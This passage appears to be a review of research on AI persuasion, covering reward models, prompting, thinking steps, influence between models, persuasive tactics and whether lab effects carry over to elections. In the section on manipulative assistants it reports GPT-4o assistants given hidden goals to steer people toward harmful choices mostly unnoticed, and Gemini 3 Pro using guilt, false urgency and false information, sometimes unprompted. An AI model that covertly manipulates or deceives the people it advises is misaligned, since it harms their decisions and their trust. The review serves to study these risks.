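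Using a reward model to choose among possible replies added 2.3 points on average. It raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. The study's headline figure, that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, probably refers to this gain. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models such as GPT-4.5, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

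Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues class using a reward model as post-training, but it did not change the persuading model. It used extra computation on each reply, as a thinking step does. The important difference may be that the reward model was trained on real people's reactions. An ordinary thinking step is not, so it might help little with persuasion unless a developer trains it that way.

Prompting helped about as much as the reward model. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, a 27% gain over a basic prompt. Personalisation, which many people worry AI will use to tailor political messages to each voter, did much less in these conversations, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and also trained models on data that included details such as age and party.

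### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive methods also tended to make models make more factual claims. Under the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the study, and for 75% among models with commercial post-training.

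This is good evidence that information matters, although, as in the debater experiments, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The link may also hold for opinions but not actions. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, strategies that made people feel they had learned more also tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but not to win more signatures (−0.16).

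Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the share depended on how the researchers had set up the model that made them.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
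|---|---|---|
| March GPT-4o instead of August GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Adding the reward model to Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (may be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Telling the large Llama to invent facts | −0.7 points (may be chance) | −2.5 points |

The information prompt also reduced accuracy. The March GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 62% with it and 78% with other prompts.

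False claims may be a side effect of making many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. The last row of the table supports this, since telling Llama to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction barely lowered its accuracy, so it was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

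The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the study. The model would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Switching the thinking step on and off

The 19-model study did not vary whether models used a thinking step. *Reasoning or Rambling?* did, but both the persuaders and their targets were models. Three of its seven models could run with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent.

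For objective questions, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and kept only questions that the target had answered correctly. They gave the persuader a wrong answer and told it to assume the answer was true and argue for it. The target then read the argument and answered again. The main measure was:

**persuasion rate = cases where the target switches to the persuader's answer ÷ all cases**

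A switch to some other wrong answer does not count. For subjective questions, the researchers used 1,000 debatable claims, which a target could support, oppose or be neutral about. The persuader tried to move the target by one step, such as from "oppose" to "neutral". Targets changed their answers more readily on subjective questions than on objective ones.

Turning on the persuader's thinking but keeping the thinking text private lowered the average persuasion rate on objective questions by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan. This comparison is the most relevant to ordinary conversations, because people rarely see a model's raw thinking.

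One possible reason for the falls is that the thinking step turns up problems with a wrong answer, and the model then writes an argument that contradicts itself. That might not happen with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A smaller test on subjective claims measured how far targets moved towards "strongly support", with 1 meaning all the way. Hunyuan scored 0.93, 0.86 and 0.90 against three targets with thinking on, and 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90 with it off. Thinking made almost no difference, although the targets were so easy to persuade that there was little room for improvement.

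The study's main result is that thinking makes models 21 percentage points more persuasive. This gain comes from showing the target the thinking text along with the argument. To find out why that helped, the researchers replaced the thinking text with other material, using Hunyuan as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, as the target.

| What the target saw besides the argument | Persuasion rate |
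|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's thinking | 65.8% |
| Blank padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random fragments of text of the same length | 61.6% |
| Hunyuan's conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced about four-fifths of the gain from real thinking, and repeating the conclusion produced a larger gain than either. The target seems to have responded mostly to length and repetition. Content still mattered somewhat, since adding Gemini's thinking made Hunyuan's argument less persuasive than it was on its own. Perhaps Gemini's text more often pointed towards a different answer.

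Adding several hundred random fragments to an argument would hardly make it more convincing to people. They also seem less sensitive to the length of reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people were a little more likely to agree with an AI's advice when they saw some of its reasoning, but seeing more of it added almost nothing. They agreed 88.7% of the time with no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. When they had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked, the figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%.

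Thinking had a clearer benefit for the models being persuaded. On objective questions, turning on the target's thinking lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader's thinking was private and by 10.4 when it was visible. That makes sense, because a model that works through the question again can return to its original answer. The results were less consistent on subjective claims. When Hunyuan was the target, thinking made it much harder to persuade when the persuader was Qwen2.5-7B, but no harder when the persuader was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

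### Training a small model to persuade

The 19-model study used its reward model only to select replies. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train the persuading model itself. They based the training on Bayesian persuasion, a game from economics in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses how much to reveal. The receiver knows that the sender has an interest in the outcome and updates their beliefs using the rules of probability.

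For example, suppose that 30 out of 100 used cars are good, and a buyer will pay for a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without an inspection, the buyer never buys, and with a perfect one, the seller sells only the 30 good cars. But suppose the seller openly commits to a lenient inspection that passes every good car and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A car that passes is then 50% likely to be good, so the buyer buys all 60 that pass. The seller sells twice as many cars as with a perfect inspection, without lying, by choosing what the buyer can learn.

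In Cheng and You's version, both players were language models. The sender argued for a claim over one or three rounds, the receiver rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the sender's reward was the rise in that rating. Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the sender, using about 2,700 examples. Training made the sender more likely to repeat whatever had raised the rating more.

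| Sender, three rounds against Llama 3.1 8B | Average rise in rating |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after training | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's score, bringing it close to that of a model more than 20 times its size. The small model also did better against two receivers it had not trained with, so it had not just learned one receiver's weaknesses. But the gain was less than a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale, and with only one round the trained model's effect was close to zero.

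DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive model, with twice GPT-4o's score, but reasoning may not be the cause, because R1 also differs from the other models in its developer, size and training data. A comparison with DeepSeek-V3 would have been much more informative, because it has the same base model but not R1's reasoning training. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the receiver's changes of mind in 149 transcripts seemed reasonable, but did not test the models' persuasiveness on them.

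### The listener can matter more than the persuader

Results like these depend heavily on which model is being persuaded. DeepSeek-R1's average effect after one round was 0.23 against Llama 3.1 8B but 1.48 against Mistral 7B, a model of similar size.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, October 2026) studied this directly with seven open-weight models. Two models labelled the same text, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choice. If they disagreed, one saw the other's label and explanation and decided again. The researchers ran each step 10 times and measured influence as the change in the probability that the model chose a given label. If a model chose "sarcastic" in 1 of 10 runs before seeing the other's answer and in 8 of 10 afterwards, the influence was 0.7.

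Larger models had more influence on average, but mostly because of pairs in which a model argued with a copy of itself. When a large and a small model from the Gemma or Llama families disagreed, the small one was at least as influential. The small Qwen model, however, had little effect on the large one. Models differed about twice as much in how easily others influenced them as in how much they influenced others.

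The only reasoning model in the set, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was also the only model that was both very persuasive and hard to sway. Laustsen and colleagues also swapped explanations between gpt-oss-20b and Llama 70B, so that each model saw its own explanation as if the other had written it. Both still gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's explanation, so content seems to matter more than the padding results suggest. This is consistent with reasoning helping, but with only one reasoning model tested, we can't tell whether reasoning or something else about the model was the cause.

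*Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), an experiment with newer models, also found large differences between pairs. The table shows its estimates for one test setting; 0 means no influence.

| Persuader | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as target | Gemma 4 31B as target | GPT-5.4 Mini as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
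| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Opus 4.6 was more persuasive than GPT-5.4 when the target was Gemma, but less persuasive when the target was GPT-5.4 Mini. Since the ranking depended on the target model, it could easily be different with people.

### The missing experiment with people

The study that comes closest to testing the thinking step with people is very small. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) had six volunteers play the person being persuaded, on topics the volunteers chose. Five graduate students then compared GPT-5's messages under a basic prompt with its messages under a prompt to reason step by step. The students judged the step-by-step version more persuasive in 38.8% of cases and less persuasive in 32.2%. Ma and colleagues do not report the difference as significant, and they did not measure whether any volunteer's opinion changed.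 GPT-5 can also think before it replies without such a prompt, so the two versions may have differed less than they seem to.

The judges saw a larger advantage for step-by-step reasoning, 50.1% to 34.9%, in working out what the volunteer thought. But a model may not need this skill to persuade people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, persuaders tried to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and holding back others. When the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 65% of the time if it could see the bot's information and preferences. When it had to ask for them, it succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 29% for human persuaders.

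Yet when people played the target, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, even though it couldn't see what they knew and wanted. Human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time, though the gap could be chance. Against the bot, o3 had revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. It may have persuaded people much as models without a thinking step do, by giving them a lot of information. There was no version of o3 without thinking to compare it with, so the experiment cannot show what its thinking contributed.

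A proper test would randomly assign people to talk with the same model with thinking either on or off, and would hide the thinking text. The researchers would need to delay the replies of the version that doesn't think, so that both groups waited equally long. They could then repeat the comparison with replies of equal length. If thinking made the model more persuasive only when reply length could vary, it would probably be working by making the model write more.

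Detecting a 1-point difference would require about 3,500 people per group if opinions before and after the conversation correlated at 0.8. An experiment with four groups would need about 14,000 people, less than a fifth as many as the 19-model study. Outside researchers could run it on models that let users turn thinking on or off, such as Claude Opus 5. The most capable models generally don't allow this, so testing them would probably require the developers' help.

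## What kinds of argument and pressure do these models use?

Models persuade mostly by open argument. They make many factual claims, respond to what the person has just said, and use a friendly tone. They also use fear, guilt and other kinds of pressure, especially when someone instructs them to, but there is little evidence that pressure works better than argument. It is less clear which arguments work best, because two large experiments had conflicting results on whether telling a model to rely on facts makes it more persuasive.

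### From open argument to pressure

The table shows how the chatbot that argues for a town's bypass might use each tactic.

| Tactic | Invented line |
|---|---|
| Many factual claims | "The bypass would cut the drive to the hospital from 19 minutes to 11, and lorries would stop using the High Street." |
| Tailored reply | "You said noise is your main worry, so look at the barrier planned for your side of the road." |
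| Rapport | "You obviously care about this town, and I'd have the same worries." |
| Moral appeal | "Is it fair that children on the High Street have to breathe these fumes?" |
| Call to act | "You could email your councillor tonight." |
| Urgency or guilt | "Tomorrow will be too late, and the next accident will be partly your fault." |
| False identity | "I'm a nurse at the hospital, and I see what these delays do to people." |

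The tactics in the first few lines give the resident something to check or think about, while those in the last two work by upsetting or deceiving them. The order is only a rough guide to how harmful each tactic is. A false statistic could mislead the resident more than mild guilt would, and a real deadline is useful information.

UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes several of these tactics in a comparison of GPT-4 with human persuaders. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two a person wrote. It also agreed with people more often and used more pleasantries, although the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. One of the main reasons GPT-4 succeeded was that it gave practical help, such as recommending particular vegan brands or universities. Such help is partly an argument and partly a call to act, because it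 makes the next step easier.

In the debates described earlier, GPT-4 presented a universal basic income to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. But this kind of tailoring may not help much. Personalisation added only 0.4 points in the 19-model study, and Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that highly customised messages did no better than a single basic argument.

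A model can also put pressure on people by continuing to defend an answer when they dispute it. The MIT Sloan School of Management describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a model's answer to a business problem. The model defended its answer more strongly as they challenged it harder. The consultants were trying to check the model's work, so persuasion can be a problem even when nobody intends to use a model to persuade.

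### Ten strategies in 4,790 conversations

Most researchers start with a list of tactics and look for them in the conversations. Chen and colleagues instead used AI to find the strategies in their November 2025 experiment. Each model had either a plain prompt, which told it to persuade, or an information prompt, which told it to persuade with facts and evidence. The analysis had four steps:

1. They chose five pairs of groups to compare, such as GPT-5 with the plain prompt and GPT-5 with the information prompt.
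2. GPT-5 mini read ten conversations from each group, along with the group's persuasive effect, and suggested three reasons for the difference. It did this for several batches and then picked out the reasons that kept recurring.
3. Chen and colleagues merged the reasons that overlapped, which left ten strategies.
4. GPT-5.2 rated how prominent each strategy was in each of the 4,790 conversations, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central).

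This approach can find strategies the researchers would not have thought of. It can also miss some, since none of the five pairs included Gemini 3. And because GPT-5 mini was told which group had been more persuasive, it may have produced plausible explanations to fit the result.

Chen and colleagues then calculated how much further people's attitudes moved, on a five-point scale, for each extra point in a strategy's rating. To check GPT-5.2's ratings, a research assistant also rated 100 conversations. The last column shows how well the two sets of ratings correlated, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

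| Strategy | Extra attitude change per rating point | Agreement with human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 0.379 | 0.91 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 0.121 | 0.61 |
| Joint problem-solving | 0.113 | 0.29 |
| Questions about the person | 0.085 | 0.46 |
| Tailored replies | 0.082 | 0.64 |
| Appeals to morals and values | 0.043 | 0.56 |
| Alternatives and compromises | 0.026 | 0.74 |
| Cited sources, evidence and numbers | 0.007 | 0.88 |
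| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 | 0.11 |
| Rebuttal | −0.334 | 0.51 |

The reported effect of calls to action is suspiciously large. Talking to a model moved people by only about 0.4 to 0.6 of a point in total, so it is hard to believe that a somewhat stronger suggestion to write to a politician could add almost 0.4.

A more likely explanation is that models urge people to act once those people already agree with them. Both prompts included an instruction to strengthen the person's view if they already shared the model's, and suggesting an action is an obvious way to do that. In one conversation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot wrote "Great, glad we're on the same page!" and then told the participant to contact their representatives. The call to action probably did little to change that person's mind.

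The rebuttal result may have the reverse problem, since a model has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing. Another experiment suggests that arguing against people does not generally backfire. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat with a bot that argued firmly against their views, one that argued against them in a more accepting way, or one that discussed a non-political topic. The people who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views.

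Chen and colleagues warn that their figures are correlations. The figures hardly change when the analysis compares only conversations with the same model and prompt (0.410 for calls to action and −0.368 for rebuttal). This rules out the explanation that the most persuasive model just happened to use more calls to action. It does not address the bigger problem that some people are easier to persuade than others, whichever model they talk to.

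Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action may explain why GPT-5 did so well with the plain prompt, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't fit this explanation. It also made more calls to action with the plain prompt than with the information prompt, yet it was less persuasive. GPT-5's average rating for calls to action was 0.61 points higher with the plain prompt. If each rating point adds 0.379 points of persuasive effect, that predicts a gap of 0.23 points. The actual gap was 0.24, but the close match is probably a coincidence.

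### Does it help to tell a model to use facts?

In the 19-model study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned eight persuasion strategies, so that who already agreed would not distort the comparison. The information prompt worked best, and its 2.3-point gain over a basic prompt was almost a point larger than the next-best strategy's.

Two techniques that campaigners use were less persuasive than the basic prompt. One was moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, which means asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judging. The models may just have been bad at these techniques, so the result doesn't show that the techniques fail when people use them.

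Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found no overall advantage. The table shows their November results on both of their measures.

| Model | Plain prompt, percentage points | Information prompt, percentage points | Plain prompt, five-point scale | Information prompt, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
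| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On the five-point scale, which is closer to the 0 to 100 scale in the 19-model study, the information prompt did better for every model except GPT-5. In the August experiment, it did better for every model except OpenAI's GPT-4.1. So the main question is why the prompt made these two OpenAI models less persuasive.

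GPT-5's drop in persuasiveness with the information prompt is unlikely to be due to chance, because it occurred on both sides of both issues. When GPT-5 argued for a $15 minimum wage, its effect fell from 28.4 points to 6.4. Claude's gain is less certain because all of it came from the minimum wage issue. On immigration, Claude was slightly less persuasive with the information prompt.

Chen and colleagues think the choice of models may explain the disagreement. That is possible, but the cause can't be a general feature of OpenAI's models, because in the 19-model study the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped an older GPT-4o.

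The plain prompts also differed between the two studies. The one in the 19-model study was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In theirs, Chen and colleagues also asked for concise replies in plain text and told the model that it didn't need to say everything at once. These instructions suit a chat that ends after 500 seconds, but the information prompt did not include them. The comparison between the plain and information prompts may therefore partly be one between short and long messages.

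The information prompt also told models to build a logical case rather than appeal to emotion. In response, GPT-5 seems to have reduced its emotional appeals more than Claude did, judging by GPT-5.2's ratings of their conversations.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information | Claude, plain | Claude, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Questions about the person | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
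| Rapport | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Moral appeals | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Hedging | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

With the information prompt, both models cited much more evidence and made fewer moral appeals. Claude kept asking questions and building rapport, but GPT-5 did much less of both, so its messages may have read more like a briefing than a conversation.

The choice of issues may also matter. The 19-model study covered 707 British issues, many of them probably unfamiliar to participants. Most Americans have already heard arguments about immigration and the minimum wage, so a model's arguments would be less likely to be new to them.

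Chen and colleagues' near-zero figure for cited evidence is also compatible with the 19-model study, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate evidence, and it gave its top rating to conversations with named sources and statistics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted every checkable claim. A chatbot could make 20 checkable claims without naming a source and get only a middling rating for evidence. The rating also mostly reflected which prompt a model was given, and the two prompts did about equally well overall.

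The most convincing explanation is that facts usually make a model more persuasive, but that telling it to use them can make it less persuasive overall if its replies become longer or less responsive. Researchers could test this by taking Chen and colleagues' plain prompt and adding only one sentence about using facts. Even if the facts made the model more persuasive, it might become less accurate, as the March GPT-4o did.

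### Assistants built to manipulate

The political experiments told models to persuade, and most of what they wrote was ordinary argument. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an assistant secretly works against the person it is advising. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o:

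- The neutral assistant tried to help the person choose well.
- The assistant with a hidden goal earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and nothing for the best one.
- The third assistant had the same hidden goal and also a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

Each participant considered three imaginary situations. Some participants made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist and one with a low price but costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

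| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to the best option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional | Switched to the best option, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the financial choices. Its abstract reports 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal. In both sets of figures, the manipulative assistants made harmful switches much more common.

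Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to make an assistant manipulative and that sophisticated tactics add little. The trial is too small to show that the tactics add little. Each group of about 39 people made about 117 choices, so the margin of error on the gap between the manipulative assistants with and without those tactics is at least 12 percentage points.

The assistant without the list also used tactics. It was instructed to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and personality weaknesses before choosing a strategy. The study therefore compared tactics that GPT-4o came up with and tactics from a list, and the result suggests that GPT-4o did not need the list.

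The assistant with the list of tactics mostly used the pleasant ones. In emotional situations, it tried to make an option feel enjoyable in 45.8% of its replies, used guilt in 5.1%, and used urgency in 0.3%. In financial situations, it distracted people or offered justifications more often, but it used urgency in only 3.0% of its replies and made up information in 3.9%.

Few people seem to have noticed the manipulation. In the financial situations, 87% of people called the assistant with a hidden goal helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the assistant also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so. The list apparently made the manipulation easier to spot but no more effective.

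The experiment's main weakness is that participants had nothing at stake. The products had no names or brands, and participants were choosing for an imaginary person with a set budget. People spending their own money might look for reviews or ask a friend. But they might also be less careful than people in an experiment, so it isn't obvious which way the results are biased.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

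Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments included a more direct test. Akbulut and colleagues counted uses of eight manipulative tactics in conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and real participants. The tactics included appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means turning someone against another group.

The model sometimes used these manipulative tactics without being told to. In one version of the experiment, researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to use the tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without telling it to use the tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics in the first version, and 8.8% did in the second.

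Using the tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the results. On public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. The version instructed to manipulate was better, though, at strengthening the views of people who already leaned towards the investment it favoured, and at changing the minds of people who had preferred a different health supplement.

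Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, which were among the tactics it used most. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned others or made them doubt what was going on around them. But these are correlations, like those for the ten strategies, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already refusing. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of tactics and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance.

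This is fairly good evidence that counting a model's manipulative tactics does not measure how dangerous it is. If a developer trained its model to stop using guilt, the model might be just as persuasive afterward, or slightly more so. The training could still be worth doing, because trying to manipulate people is wrong even when it fails.

Manipulation may depend heavily on people not noticing it. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked with a manipulative agent moved 15.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the belief it was pushing. When the screen flagged the agent's tactics during the conversation, people moved only 3.3 points. The flags might have worked by helping people recognise each tactic, or just by warning them that the agent was not on their side. Showing some people the same number of flags at random points would help separate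 these explanations.

### People argue back less with an AI

Part of a model's persuasive power may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

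People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said an AI is harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people defend their own view less because they see little point in arguing with something that won't change its mind.

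The design is strong because both groups received replies from the same source. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, and people might argue just as hard with an AI about abortion or immigration.

Other evidence is mixed. PsyPost reports that people in the GPT-4 debates shifted their opinions more if they believed their opponent was an AI. That fits Tomaino's finding, but the researchers did not randomly assign this belief, and people who had changed their minds may have been more likely to guess that they had faced an AI. But *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which the change in belief did not depend on whether people saw their partner as an AI or a human. Perhaps people who believe a conspiracy theory argue back whoever they are talking to.

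Tomaino's finding is compatible with the weak effect of labelling written messages as AI-generated, because someone reading a message has no chance to change the writer's mind, whether the writer is a person or an AI. The effect Tomaino found might appear only in conversations.

If the effect is real, it could explain some of AI's lead over champion debaters, because many participants could probably tell when they were talking with a model. It could also explain part of the drop when researchers slowed the AI down, since people may have argued more with a version that seemed more human.

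## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to the world?

Persuasion probably carries over from experiments when people are already willing to talk with a model, but getting them to talk with one is much harder. Most people ignore messages from strangers, and campaigns that used AI to contact voters in 2026 had little visible success.

In nearly all the experiments, researchers have paid participants to read and reply. Even the money Claude raised in its contest with canvassers came from a bonus that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had just given participants. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up for long conversations, whereas a canvasser at the door must first get people to listen. Tadepalli thinks participants also hold their beliefs fairly loosely and trust the chatbot by default.

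The point about loosely held beliefs is the least convincing of these, because people usually sign up before they know what they will discuss. For example, Chen and colleagues assigned the policy at random. The point about attention is much stronger.

### Most people don't reply

A few campaigns in the November 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, according to Tadepalli. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal Science, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

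The number of people a campaign persuades depends on three things:

**people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who change their minds**

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot persuades 10% of those who reply, or 1,700 people. A chatbot twice as persuasive would win over 3,400, and even one that persuaded everyone who replied would win over only 17,000 of the million. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, criticises researchers for focusing on how persuasive a message is per person and paying too little attention to how many people see it.

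Simon makes much the same argument, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part. He cites an estimate that winning over one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional means. A model can write a message for almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach voters.

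However, the people who do reply may be very attentive. In the texting campaign, 10% to 20% of them stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times longer than the conversations in most experiments.

### The midterms and the failed influence operations

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. About 90% of this came from Republicans, who lost heavily. Tadepalli also compares the results with the polls. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

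This is good evidence that AI did not decide the election, but weak evidence about whether chatbots are persuasive. Viewers can't argue with an advertisement that AI helped to make, as they can with a chatbot. The texting campaigns were also too small to affect the totals. Even if a party had texted every voter in the country and won over a fifth of the 1.7% who replied, its support would have risen by about a third of a percentage point, which is too little to detect when the polls are off by four points.

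Foreign influence operations have done badly too. In its first report on operations that used ChatGPT, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may well be right, but nobody seems to have measured the accounts' effect.

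### Forethought's estimate

In an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch estimates how good AI is at persuasion overall, using four rough levels: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and well beyond the best humans. Linch's best guess is that AI is between the median person and the median professional.

Linch places models at a lower level than their wins over champion debaters might suggest, mostly because Linch defines persuasion broadly. The definition includes building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what large groups believe, and inventing new ideologies. A typed conversation on a fixed topic tests only a small part of this. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, which suggest a higher level.

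Whether this is reasonable depends on what the estimate is for. Difficulty getting attention limits how much influence AI has now, but low response rates to text messages are mostly irrelevant to what a model could do to someone who is already listening. Linch also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting models lie freely.

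In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future.

### Experiments around real elections

Choosing a subject that people already care about can make an experiment more realistic. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the leading candidates in an election in the United States, Canada or Poland.

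In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, a short conversation about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, far less than the 9.4-point average in the 19-model study. Most Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates, so a chatbot had less to tell them. The result suggests that experiments on unfamiliar policies overstate what a model could do in a presidential election.

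The effects were still large for political persuasion. Simon reports that the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, and Tadepalli describes the effects across the three countries as several times larger than those of typical political ads. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but these were not always accurate. In the American experiment, the model that argued for Trump made more false statements than the one that argued for Harris.

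Experts who reviewed the American results for Nature were cautious about what the findings meant for elections. One pointed out that someone whose score moves from 100 to 98 has not changed their vote. Another worried that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters, who also have distractions and may be cynical about politics. The experiment did not record whether or how anyone voted.

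These experiments show that models can shift views even on famous politicians, which partly resolves one doubt about whether persuasion carries over to the world. They don't test whether models would reach people outside a study, because the researchers recruited participants from online survey panels.

### Signing a real petition

The petition experiments measured behavior. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that, in a study of 14,779 UK adults, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed from about 21% to about 40%.

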